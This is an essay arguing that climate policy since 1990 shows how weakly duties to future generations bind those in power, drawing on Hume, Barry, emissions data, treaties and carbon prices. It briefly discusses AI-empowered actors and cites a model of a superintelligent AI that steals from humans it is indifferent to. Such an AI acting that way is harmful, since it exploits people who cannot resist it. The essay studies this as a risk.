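# Climate inaction as evidence of how weakly duties to people who cannot retaliate bind those in power

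## Duties to people who cannot retaliate

A non-reciprocal duty is one that a person, firm or government owes to people who can neither return a benefit nor punish a breach. People not yet born are the largest such group. They will live with the climate, debts and waste that the living leave behind, but they cannot reward or penalise anyone alive now. Most people and nearly all governments say they owe future people something. Climate policy since about 1990 has been a well-documented test of that claim, because those who burn coal, oil and gas benefit at once, while much of the damage comes after their deaths.

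Some writers think AI could make a few people or institutions so powerful that everyone else would have to rely on their goodwill. The climate record is relevant to that possibility because it is one of the few large bodies of evidence on what people do for others who have no power over them.

### Rough equality as a condition of justice

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a rational species living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist them. However badly humans provoked these creatures, they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume concluded that the laws of humanity would oblige us to "give gentle usage to these creatures", but that justice would not restrain how we treated them. They could own nothing against our will, and our kindness would be the only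 check on us.

The conclusion follows from Hume's account of justice. He took justice to mean, above all, rules about property, and held that these rules get all their force from being useful. He tested this idea by considering different circumstances. Nobody divides air into yours and mine, because there is plenty for all. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will keep them alive, and nobody calls it a crime. Rules of justice are useful between these extremes, where goods are scarce but not desperately so, and where people favour themselves but can learn the advantages of fair dealing. The case of the weak creatures adds another requirement, "a degree of equality". A strong man has something to gain from a rule that limits everybody if it spares him other people's resistance, but if they cannot resist, he gives things up and gets nothing in return.

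The political philosopher John Rawls included the same requirement in what he called the circumstances of justice. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) quotes his version, in which people's powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, and the united force of others can block anyone's plans. People can be roughly equal in this sense even if some are much stronger than others. For example, the strongest man in a village meets the condition if his neighbours can stop him by acting together.

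Hume thought the duty of gentle usage survives the loss of equality because he saw kindness and justice as different sorts of virtue. As Shmidt (2014) explains in *The "Progress of the Sentiments" in Hume's Political Philosophy*, natural virtues such as beneficence and clemency do good in each single act, and people approve of them directly, through sympathy. Justice is an artificial virtue. A single just act may do harm, and the benefit comes only when people keep to a general scheme. Kindness therefore doesn't depend on the other party keeping a bargain. It does depend on fellow feeling, and Hume's own examples are not encouraging about how far that reaches. The duty of kindness failed in the first human case he mentioned, in which Europeans imagined themselves to stand in this unequal relation to the American Indians and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

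Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls Hume's passage about the weak creatures controversial. It also fits oddly with his earlier *Treatise*, which, as the article *Hume on Resentment* points out, had not mentioned equality of power as a condition of justice. The article offers a more charitable reading, that nobody can depend on conventions that serve the strong to govern how the strong treat the weak. On this reading, the passage leaves open what the weak deserve and makes a prediction about conduct, which evidence can bear on.

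### Why future people fall outside the condition

The political philosopher Brian Barry applied these conditions to future generations in an essay in Barry and Sikora's *Obligations to Future Generations* (1978). *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice* (Brandstedt, 2015) quotes the central passage. Barry thought moderate selfishness would persist, but he was less sure about moderate scarcity, since the whole human race may one day be destitute. He was certain that we and our successors could not be equals, because "time's arrow" lets us affect them "while depriving them of the ability to affect us".

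Power among the living shifts, as when a subject people wins independence or a child grows up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes the imbalance between the living and remote future people as permanent. The entry allows one partial exception. If the living have interests in what happens after their deaths, such as the completion of a project, later people could set those interests back. This gives later people only weak leverage, and none over anyone who does not care what happens after they die.

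Barry treated the case of future people as an objection to Hume, not as proof that we owe them nothing. Red Cloud, a Sioux chief, wanted justice from the whites. A consistent follower of Hume would have to tell him that justice did not apply, because the rifle was superior to the bow and arrow. Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa would likewise fall outside the circumstances of justice, though they were plainly unjust. Barry therefore rejected rough equality as a condition of justice and held that there is a standard of justice independent of what suits the parties.

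Brandstedt keeps a version of the condition but thinks it should apply to the balance between living people who would ignore the future and those who speak up for it, not between the living and the unborn. He thinks the first group cannot simply dominate the second, but offers this as a reasonable conjecture about present societies that needs empirical examination.

### Existence, acceptance and binding

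Much of this argument is about whether non-reciprocal duties exist, at least as duties of justice. Theories of rights divide on the same point. Under the will theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a person holds a right only if they can exercise it over someone else's conduct, which remote future people cannot do with ours. Under the interest theory, it is enough that the right would protect an interest they will have. Emissions figures cannot decide between the two theories, because a duty that everybody breaks may still be a duty.

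Whether people accept the duty is a separate matter. They accept it if they sincerely believe that they owe it and that it should guide what they do. Opinion surveys, treaties and public commitments are evidence of acceptance, but not proof.

What the climate record can speak to is whether the duty, once accepted, binds. A duty binds to the degree that accepting it changes conduct, at a cost to whoever accepts it, without enforcement by those it protects. (Hume wrote that we should be "bound" to gentle usage, and meant that we ought to give it. Binding in the present sense depends on whether anyone does.)

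A duty can bind hardly anyone even when everyone accepts it. For example, at a mountain hut with no warden, the custom might be for each party to split enough firewood for the next, whom it will never meet. All summer, every party could write in the visitors' book that this is a good custom and that it intends to follow it, and the woodshed could still be empty by August.

The amount of wood in the shed doesn't show how strongly the duty to leave some for later parties bound the people who came before. If the shed is half full, one party may have left wood it had split but couldn't burn, and another may have left some because friends were a day behind and would complain. If the shed is empty, the axe may have broken. The evidence that counts is wood people split because they accepted the custom, when they would rather have rested and nobody arriving later could find out who they were.

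Climate action shows that a duty binds those in power only if it requires them to give something up. Gardiner observes in *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* that if protecting the climate fully served the interests of the living, their doing it would show only that they can pursue those interests effectively. A country that builds solar farms because they are the cheapest source of power, for example, makes no sacrifice by doing so.

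The strong may also hold back out of calculation. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an acquisitive AI, much stronger than humans and indifferent to their welfare, that chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. If people can move to a rival AI, unlimited theft drives them away and cuts the thief's future income, so it steals less. If they are trapped, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, and the AI then takes only some of their output. The AI appears moderate in both situations, but in neither does it act out of duty. The term restraint is better kept for giving up a gain one could safely take, for the sake of others.

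The definition of binding allows for enforcement by third parties. If voters impose a carbon tax on themselves for the sake of people born in 2100, the duty has bound them even though a tax office collects the money, because the people the tax protects had no means of demanding it.

Even without emissions data, there are reasons to expect the duty to bind weakly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, suggests that people are likely to comply less reliably with obligations to remote generations, partly because the living do not know who those people will be or what they will want, and partly because the imbalance of power never changes.

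### AI-empowered actors

An AI-empowered actor is a person, firm or government that AI makes so capable that it no longer depends on other people's work, consent or restraint. Rulers and owners have so far needed all three. Soldiers can desert, workers can strike and populations can revolt. These possibilities protect people who have no other claim on the powerful, whether or not the powerful care about them.

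Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a model of how such protection could end. It describes bargaining between humanity and AI, but Mohseni adds that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it, and what then counts is how much the controllers care about everyone else. Suppose they do not care at all. Let θ stand for the controllers' independence, the fraction of full output they could produce with no help from others. Let γ stand for the loss that others could inflict if bargaining broke down, also as a fraction of full output. Let x be the share of resources that others need in order to live as well as they did before AI. An agreement that the controllers prefer to a breakdown, and that leaves the others better off than before, can exist only if

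x < (1 − θ) + γ

The term 1 − θ measures how much the controllers need other people, and γ measures how much they have to fear from them. If others need a fifth of resources, x is 0.2. When θ is 0.7 and γ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.35 and the condition holds. If θ rises to 0.95 and γ falls to 0.01, the right-hand side falls to 0.06 and no such agreement is possible. When θ is 1 and γ is 0, every unit left to others is a pure loss to the controllers, and only their care for others could explain why they leave any.

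Future people supply nothing that the living need and cannot inflict losses on them. AI might put some living people in the same position relative to others, which is why the two cases are worth comparing. Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that as AI improves, those in power will depend less on other people, who will in turn be less able to inflict losses on them. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, those in power might continue to depend on other people.

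Hibbard, in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, also worries about the people who control AI rather than AI itself. He describes a loop in which wealth buys intelligence and intelligence brings more wealth, and he thinks the greatest threat is superior intelligence combined with corruptible human nature. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar write about AI systems that might themselves count as persons, but their account of where rough equality comes from is useful here. They trace it to the limits of the human body, since humans are vulnerable, they die, and they cannot be in two places at once. A human owner of AI still has these limits. Systems that can copy themselves, keep watch and act on the owner's behalf would make up for some of them, though it is uncertain how much.

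### The steps from climate to AI

The argument from climate conduct to AI-empowered actors runs in four steps, and each can fail for its own reasons.

1. People and governments accept a duty to future generations. For this to carry weight, the acceptance has to be sincere, and specific enough that conduct could breach it. A government that says it owes posterity "something" can never be caught out, whereas one that has signed up to a temperature limit can. If the professions were empty, inaction would show that few people hold the duty, and would reveal nothing about how well it binds those who do.

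2. Their conduct falls short of what they accepted. Showing this takes a standard for what the duty asks, and also an estimate of what the same people would have done without it. Emissions that drop in a recession are no credit to anyone's conscience. Emissions that rise may still have risen less than they otherwise would, so a growing total does not by itself put the binding force at zero.

3. Other causes do not account for the whole shortfall. Countries may hold back because others will not pay their share. Companies may block laws that most citizens want, and some citizens may doubt the science. Gardiner argues that institutions can fail to register a concern for the future that people really have. Any of these could produce inaction among people who take the duty seriously. Nor can one simply subtract them. If two causes are each enough to prevent action, removing one changes nothing,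 and causes may also feed on each other: it is easier to lobby against a carbon tax when the people with most to lose from its defeat have no vote. This step therefore needs experiments and historical cases in which some of the rival causes were absent.

4. Whatever weakness remains carries over to AI-empowered actors. That requires it to come from what the two situations share, the inability of the affected people to answer back, and not from something peculiar to the unborn. Living people have names and faces and can say what they want. If the living neglect posterity mainly because posterity is anonymous, an AI-empowered actor might treat its contemporaries a good deal better than the climate record suggests. If the neglect comes mainly from impunity, it would not. The Indians in Hume's example were not anonymous to the Europeans who dealt with them, which is some reason to take impunity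 seriously as the explanation.

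## What governments and citizens accepted, and what they did

Over three decades, governments have stated their duty to future people in increasingly precise terms, so their conduct can now be checked against those terms.

### Treaties, a declaration and a court opinion

In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which they have held all later climate talks. Its first principle is that the parties should "protect the climate system for the benefit of present and future generations of humankind". Its objective is to keep greenhouse gases below the level at which they would interfere dangerously with the climate, but the treaty does not define that level. Industrialised countries agreed to try to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, the treaty's only dated aim. As a group they did so, largely because industry in the former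 Soviet bloc had collapsed, but emissions in the United States rose by about 15 per cent over the same period.

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries agreed to hold warming to "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement mentions future people only in its preamble, where "intergenerational equity" comes last in a list of things that parties should respect, promote and consider. Its binding duties are mostly procedural. Each country must submit a national climate pledge (its own emissions target, officially a nationally determined contribution), replace it every five years, and pursue policies that aim to meet it. Missing the target is not in itself a breach, and the committee that reviews compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

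In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations without a vote, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In it, heads of state and government resolved to act responsibly to safeguard the "needs and interests of future generations". The declaration creates no legal obligations and sets no emissions figure, so it would be hard to show that a government had breached it.

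The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held unanimously in an advisory opinion of July 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate. These duties arise under treaties and under customary law, which also applies to states that have not joined the treaties. The court treated 1.5°C as the primary goal of the Paris Agreement. It held that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that the pledges together must be capable of meeting the goal. A state that breaches its duties may owe reparation to those it injures.

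The Court was more reserved about future generations. It treated equity between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules, and held that states must consider the interests of future people when they design and carry out climate policy. Only states can bring cases before the Court, so future people depend on a present government to bring a case for them. The opinion is not legally binding, though national courts may follow it.

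A government that accepted all this accepted terms specific enough to breach. Whether it was sincere is harder to establish, because signing required little and nobody had the power to punish a signatory that did nothing. One episode suggests that governments did take the wording seriously. On the last day of the Paris talks, American officials objected to a sentence saying that rich countries "shall" lead with economy-wide targets, and the agreement went through only after "shall" became "should". A legally binding target would probably have needed the consent of the US Senate, which the officials did not expect to get. They wanted to be less tightly bound, but they would have had no reason to contest the wording if they had thought the promise was empty.

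### What citizens told interviewers

The largest survey of ordinary people's willingness to pay comes from Andre, Boneva, Chopra and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. They added questions to the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022. Interviewers spoke to almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, which together produce about 96 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

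The main question was whether respondents would be willing to contribute 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine per cent agreed, and another 6 per cent would have given a smaller amount. Even more supported action by others, with 86 per cent saying that people in their country should try to fight global warming and 89 per cent wanting their government to do more.

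Andre and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their compatriots would give the 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, 26 points too low. People who expect most others to refuse have a reason to hold back even if they care about those not yet born.

The 69 per cent is weak evidence of what people would do, because nobody collected the money and saying yes makes a good impression on an interviewer. In a separate American sample, Andre and colleagues found that people who said they would contribute also gave more to a climate charity. The answers therefore reflect a real difference between people, but they don't show that 69 per cent would keep paying if they were charged every month.

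It is even weaker evidence of what people think they owe future generations, since the question did not mention them. Willingness tended to be higher in hotter and poorer countries, where the heat is already doing damage. A farmer in the Sahel who says yes may be thinking of next year's harvest. A person who would give up 1 per cent might also refuse 3 per cent, or a ban on gas boilers, and the answers to this question cannot show which supporters would accept more.

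The survey makes it less likely that emissions rose simply because most people thought global warming was no business of theirs.

### Emissions and expected warming

The figures on conduct come mainly from two annual reports. The Global Carbon Budget, by an international team of scientists called the Global Carbon Project, covers CO2 from fossil fuels and from land-use changes such as deforestation. *Global carbon budget* (2026), published by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives the latest results. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) Emissions Gap Report covers all greenhouse gases. The emissions gap is the difference between the emissions that pledges or policies lead to and those that a temperature goal allows.

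UNEP published its 2026 edition in October, and the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian (2026) reported its warming projections. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by a group of independent analysts, gives estimates close to UNEP's. UNEP uses some of the Tracker's data, so each set of estimates only partly confirms the other.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
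| Fossil CO2 emissions, 1990 | about 23 billion tonnes | Global Carbon Project |
| Fossil CO2 emissions, 2015 | about 35 billion tonnes | Global Carbon Project |
| Fossil CO2 emissions, 2026 (projected) | 38.2 billion tonnes | CSIRO |
| Total CO2 emissions including land use, 2026 (projected) | 43.3 billion tonnes | CSIRO |
| Warming by 2100 under current policies | 2.8°C | UNEP, in Mail & Guardian |
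| | 2.7°C | Climate Action Tracker |
| Warming by 2100 if countries meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | Both |
| Warming by 2100 if they also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | Both |

Fossil CO2 emissions are about two-thirds higher than in 1990. According to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026), they reached a record in 2025, and the Global Carbon Project expects them to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, partly because the war in Iran has raised the price of oil. The margin of error runs from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. The project still expects total CO2 emissions to rise, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, partly because of peat fires and forest damage in southeast Asia.

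Earlier falls in fossil emissions also came with crises. CSIRO plots emissions since 1960 and marks dips at the two oil shocks, the break-up of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis of 2009 and the Covid pandemic, which brought the largest fall, of 5.7 per cent. After each dip, emissions climbed again, generally to new highs. A policy that works gradually would not appear as a dip, so policies may still have had some effect. But the chart shows no year in which global emissions clearly fell because governments had decided to protect future generations.

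Much of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so the more one generation emits, the less the next can emit within the same warming limit. CSIRO estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. That is less than four years of emissions at the 2026 rate. For 2°C, the figure is 1,035 billion tonnes, or 24 years.

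### Weak pledges and weak policies

Governments' pledges are too weak to meet the more ambitious Paris limit of 1.5°C. Expected warming is 2.8°C under current policies and would be 2.6°C if governments kept their pledges, so most of the gap comes from the pledges themselves. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the best path to 1.5°C that UNEP still considers possible requires cutting emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. If every country kept its pledge, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent, about a quarter to a third of that.

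A government that misses its pledge has failed to do something specific that it agreed to do. One that pledges too little has accepted the general goal but not its own share of the work, so it can claim to have kept its word. The International Court of Justice rejected that defence when it held that pledges must be adequate to the goal. Most of the shortfall comes from pledges that are too small. This suggests that governments feel bound mainly by numerical promises they have made themselves, but it could equally suggest that they promise only what they were going to do anyway.

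The record of the G20, a group of the largest economies, gives some support to the less generous reading. Of its members, UNEP expects only China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies. As Mail & Guardian points out, India's target is for emissions relative to the size of its economy, so India can meet it while its total emissions rise. A target that a country can meet under its current policies requires no restraint. Mexico is the only G20 member whose latest plan strengthens its 2030 target.

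Much of the promised improvement is also decades away. If countries meet their net-zero targets, under which they would remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit, expected warming falls from 2.6°C to 2.1°C. Most of these targets fall in 2050 or later. Distant targets have a large effect on any projection to 2100 because they cover more years. Even so, avoiding that half a degree depends on promises that almost none of today's ministers will be in office to keep. Climate Action Tracker warns that without credible policies and immediate implementation, such targets risk becoming "empty promises".

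UNEP has had to change the path against which it measures the emissions gap. In 2025 it used a path to 1.5°C that assumed cuts had begun in 2020. Governments waited so long that this path is no longer available, so the 2026 edition uses one on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's own summary, the gap in 2035 measured against the new path is 16 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts all greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. Against the old path it would have been 25 billion, so the change makes the gap look nine billion tonnes smaller.

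The new path also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century and storing it permanently. According to Mail & Guardian, that equals about eight years of emissions at the 2024 level, and UNEP is not certain anyone can do it on that scale. Much of the work would fall to people who are now children or not yet born.

World totals hide large differences between countries. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their greenhouse gas emissions and 124 increased them, according to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth (2026). The cuts came to 1.8 billion tonnes and the increases to 7.2 billion, four times as much, according to the summary reprinted by Desdemona Despair.

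Not every increase in emissions is a breach of duty. Under the 1992 convention, rich countries should take the lead, and an average Indian still emits about 2 tonnes of fossil CO2 a year, against roughly 14 for an average American. A government that builds power stations for people with little electricity is also meeting a duty to living citizens. The case against rich countries is stronger. According to the summary, emissions have yet to peak in several countries with high emissions per person and a long history of emitting.

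### The withdrawal of the United States

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. It had left once before, in November 2020, and rejoined three months later under a new president. Any party may leave on a year's notice, without penalty.

Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that the Trump administration ordered coal-fired power stations to stay open longer than planned, relaxed fuel-efficiency standards for cars, and ended tax credits for solar and wind projects. It also reports that the Environmental Protection Agency reversed its own finding that greenhouse gases threaten human health and welfare. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than those of any other country, according to the UNEP report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). UNEP attributes the rise to growing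 demand for electricity and a recovery in coal power.

The American withdrawal has a modest direct effect on temperature. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American pledge and net-zero target adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to warming by 2100. *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, published by Inside Climate News shortly before the withdrawal took effect, put the figure at about 0.1°C.

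The withdrawal is hard to classify as evidence about duty. The administration argues that the international system places unfair burdens on Americans, and its environmental agency now disputes the harm. A government that rejects the duty, or the science behind it, is not ignoring a duty it accepts. But earlier American governments did accept the duty, and their acceptance did not bind this one. To protect people living in 2100, American governments would have to keep a commitment through about twenty presidential terms.

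The withdrawal also distorted the statistics, because a country can close the gap between what it has pledged and what its policies will deliver by dropping the pledge as well as by keeping it. The gap across countries appears to have narrowed since the previous year, but Mail & Guardian reports that this is largely because UNEP replaced the American pledge with current American policies in its calculations. Without that change there was little progress.

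### No agreement in Antalya

At their annual meeting in Dubai in 2023, the parties to the 1992 convention agreed for the first time to move away from fossil fuels. In November 2026, at COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, they could not agree to repeat that commitment, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* reports. Talks ran almost 50 hours past their scheduled end, and delegates adopted neither of the two general texts that together would have made up an "Antalya Pact".

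The last draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. It kept its references to carbon capture and storage, which opponents feared producers would use to justify extracting more coal, oil and gas. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected. Down To Earth reported that the EU also rejected the idea that consensus could justify a weak result.

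This collapse is a poor guide to what the typical government thinks it owes anyone, because the annual meetings decide by consensus and a few determined governments can block a text that most others want. Some governments refused the Antalya text because its demands were too weak. Delegates also reached several narrower decisions. They set up a technical group on measuring adaptation to climate change and extended a programme on helping workers and communities through the change to clean energy, but they failed to extend the programme on cutting emissions.

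Still, the dispute was about whether to repeat a sentence they had all accepted three years earlier, and repeating it would not have closed any mines.

### Promised money

Climate finance is money that richer countries provide or raise to help poorer ones cut emissions and cope with damage. Most of the people it is meant to help are alive now, and their governments take part in the negotiations. Unlike the unborn, they can complain, but they have little power to make anyone pay.

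In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise 100 billion dollars a year in climate finance by 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official tally, counted 83.3 billion for 2020 and 89.6 billion for 2021. The total reached 115.9 billion in 2022, two years late. Much of the money came as loans. The charity Oxfam, which counted only the value of the help to the recipients and left out projects with little to do with climate, estimated in 2024 that the 2022 total was worth between 28 and 35 billion dollars.

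Governments have since made larger promises. In 2024 they set a goal of at least 300 billion dollars a year by 2035, with rich countries in the lead. In 2025 they agreed to triple the part meant for adaptation, also by 2035. In Antalya they could not agree which starting figure to triple or how to track progress, so nobody can currently calculate whether they are on course. Down To Earth reported that the draft text put developing countries' needs at 455 to 584 billion dollars a year, and annual adaptation needs alone at about 305 billion. Governments offered no new money for loss and damage, the harm that countries can no longer prevent or adapt to.

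People who could speak for themselves got the sum they had been promised, but it came late and, by Oxfam's figures, was worth perhaps a third of its face value. They did better than people with no voice at all might expect to, but the comparison is loose because donors had other reasons to pay. One is that the money buys emissions cuts, which benefit donors too.

### Slower growth and lower projections

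Emissions would probably have risen faster without these agreements. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief. Growth in total CO2 emissions slowed more sharply, to 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade from 1.7 per cent in the decade before, according to CSIRO.

CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while their fossil CO2 emissions fell significantly, up from 22 in the previous decade. The 40 economies produce 26 per cent of the world's fossil CO2. These counts cover only emissions within a country's borders, so a country can improve its figures by importing steel that it used to make. China, which produces 32 per cent of fossil CO2, is not lowering its emissions by moving production abroad. The Global Carbon Project expects China's emissions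 to fall by 0.9 per cent in 2026 after two years of slow growth.

The outlook for warming has also improved. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for about 4°C of warming, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. UNEP now estimates 2.8°C under current policies. The difference of more than a degree would matter a great deal to people living in 2100, and anyone who claims that the duty to them has achieved nothing has to explain it.

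Most of that improvement is several years old. Climate Action Tracker kept its estimate for current policies at 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024, then raised it to 2.7°C, mainly because of better data. It says government action has stalled for five years. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) records a recent fall in UNEP's estimates, from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, but Inside Climate News reports that a change of method accounted for a third of the drop in that year's projections.

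Policy caused some of the slowdown. For its 2026 report, UNEP drew on more than 220 evaluations that compared emissions under a policy with an estimate of what they would have been without it. Mail & Guardian reports that electricity policies cut emissions by an average of 9 per cent, and carbon taxes and trading schemes by 5 to 13 per cent, though results varied widely with design and place. These effects are small next to the 45 per cent cut that UNEP's path requires by 2035.

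Technology has had a larger effect than forecast. Since 2015 the world's renewable power capacity has grown three times as fast as projected in UNEP's scenarios, and solar capacity seven times as fast. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, equal to more than a quarter of actual fossil emissions. The power sector's emissions fell by 0.9 per cent that year, while the world's fossil CO2 emissions rose by 0.7 per cent.

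It is uncertain how much of this was due to a sense of duty to future people. Building solar power is no sacrifice where it is the cheapest option. But solar panels were expensive for decades, and German households, among others, paid extra on their electricity bills for the early ones. Some supporters of that policy had their grandchildren in mind, while others wanted jobs in a new industry or less Russian gas. The evaluations that UNEP collected measure policies' effects on emissions and cannot distinguish supporters who acted for the sake of the future from those who had something to gain.

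## What the price of emissions says about the weight given to future people

The price a government charges for emitting CO2 gives some indication of whose interests it considers when setting climate policy. The charge shows how much cost the government will impose on living people to prevent a tonne of emissions, and economists have estimated how much harm a tonne does. If the charge is far below the harm, either the government gives some of the victims little weight or something else is keeping the charge low.

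### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated money value of all present and future harm from emitting one more tonne of CO2. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published influential estimates in 2023. The economist Maureen Cropper, who reviewed them, lists the four steps of the calculation in the EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023).

1. Economists project population, output and emissions, as a range of possible paths.
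2. They run a climate model along each path twice, the second time with some extra CO2, and record the difference in temperature and sea level in every later year.
3. They put a money value on that difference, counting such things as deaths from heat, lost crops and flooded buildings.
4. They convert each year's harm into its value today and add up the years.

The third step uses damage functions, equations that turn a change in climate into a loss of money. The EPA used three, built by different methods, and the Cost of Carbon Project's *Technical Elements* takes their similar results as a sign that the estimate is robust. But the three may share gaps. *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, objects that the EPA's figures leave out growing evidence that climate change affects long-term economic growth.

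### Discounting

The fourth step determines how much harm to later people counts today. At a discount rate of r a year, harm worth D in t years has a present value of

D / (1 + r)^t

Flood damage of $1,000 in a hundred years is valued at $138 today at a discount rate of 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and a little over $1 at 7 per cent. Because CO2 does harm for so long, small changes in the rate greatly change the estimated damage from emitting it. For a tonne emitted in 2020, the EPA estimated the damage at $120 with a starting rate of 2.5 per cent, $190 with 2 per cent and $340 with 1.5 per cent.

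A high rate does not always mean that someone is slighting the unborn. Economists often build the rate from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

In the discount rate ρ + ηg, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If people in 2125 are much richer than people today, losing a dollar will hurt them less, and ηg discounts the loss for that reason alone. The other term, ρ, lowers the value of people's wellbeing merely because they live later. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, long set ρ at 1.5 per cent, so that the wellbeing of someone alive in a century counts for 23 per cent as much as that of someone alive now. The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, used 0.1 per cent in 2006, which raises that figure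 to 90 per cent.

The EPA based its value on market interest rates rather than moral grounds, looking for a combination of ρ and η that would reproduce what people earn on safe investments. The Center on Global Energy Policy thinks markets are a poor guide for this choice because they do not reflect the ethics of trading one generation's welfare against another's. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, also uses markets but arrives at a rate of 7 per cent, the average return on the New York Stock Exchange over two centuries.

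The argument for using market returns is serious. At 7 per cent, $1,000 would grow to about $868,000 in a hundred years, so if spending it on flood prevention would save less than that, future people would be better off with the money. But they will get it only if somebody invests it, leaves it alone for a century and then pays it to the people whose houses flood. Norway's oil fund does something like this for future Norwegians, but nobody has set up such a fund for future Bangladeshis.

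Uncertainty about the discount rate is also a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. The average present value of $1,000 of harm in 200 years is then about $68, nearly all of it from the 1 per cent case. A single rate of 1.35 per cent would give the same result, even though the two rates average 3 per cent. The EPA therefore uses a rate that starts at 2 per cent and declines over time, as the Institute for Policy Integrity explains.

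### The range of estimates

The official American figure was $42 under Obama, $7 or less in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden, according to Kemp and Van Doren (2025), who attribute much of the change to discount rates. The first Trump administration also lowered the figure by counting only harm inside the United States. The second told agencies to ignore climate damage when writing rules unless the law requires them to count it, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*.

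Academic estimates vary even more. *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) cites a database of about 11,500 estimates from 147 studies, with a median of $103 and a mean of $165. A few very high estimates pull up the mean. Moore and colleagues (2024) combined published estimates with a survey of experts and found an average of $283, with a 90 per cent range of $32 to $874.

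### What emitters pay

Governments charge for emissions directly through carbon taxes and emissions trading systems, in which firms need a permit for each tonne they emit. They also charge indirectly through fuel taxes, but they reduce the effect of these charges by subsidising fossil fuels. The effective carbon price is the average amount emitters pay per tonne across all emissions, minus those subsidies.

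Carbon taxes and trading systems cover just over 29 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The price has doubled in ten years. Averaged over all emissions, covered or not, it is about $6 a tonne, or 6 per cent of the median estimate of harm per tonne. Governments collect even less, about $2 for each tonne the world emitted in 2025 ($107 billion in total), largely because they give many allowances away. The French research institute I4CE found in *Global carbon accounts 2025* (2025) that about 74 per cent of covered emissions cost less than $20 a tonne.

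The OECD's *Government support for fossil fuels remains high despite a 10% decline* (2025) puts the average net price of emissions in 2023 at €15 a tonne, or about $16. Fuel taxes contributed about €13, trading systems €5 and carbon taxes less than €1, while subsidies took off roughly €4 (OECD, 2025). These figures exclude the United States.

The net price had been €19 in 2021. Energy then became much more expensive, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and governments responded by cutting fuel taxes and subsidising fuel. This shows how readily they will reduce the price of emissions when it hurts people who can complain.

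Black, Celniak and colleagues (2025), in *Underpriced and Overused*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimate that governments provided $725 billion in fuel subsidies in 2024 by keeping prices below the cost of supply. That is nearly seven times what they raised from carbon pricing the following year. The poorest fifth of households receive 8 cents of each subsidy dollar, so helping the poor is a weak justification. The paper's better-known figure of $6.7 trillion in "implicit" subsidies represents harm that fuel prices leave out, including air pollution and traffic congestion as well as climate damage, rather than money paid out.

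### Three benchmark prices

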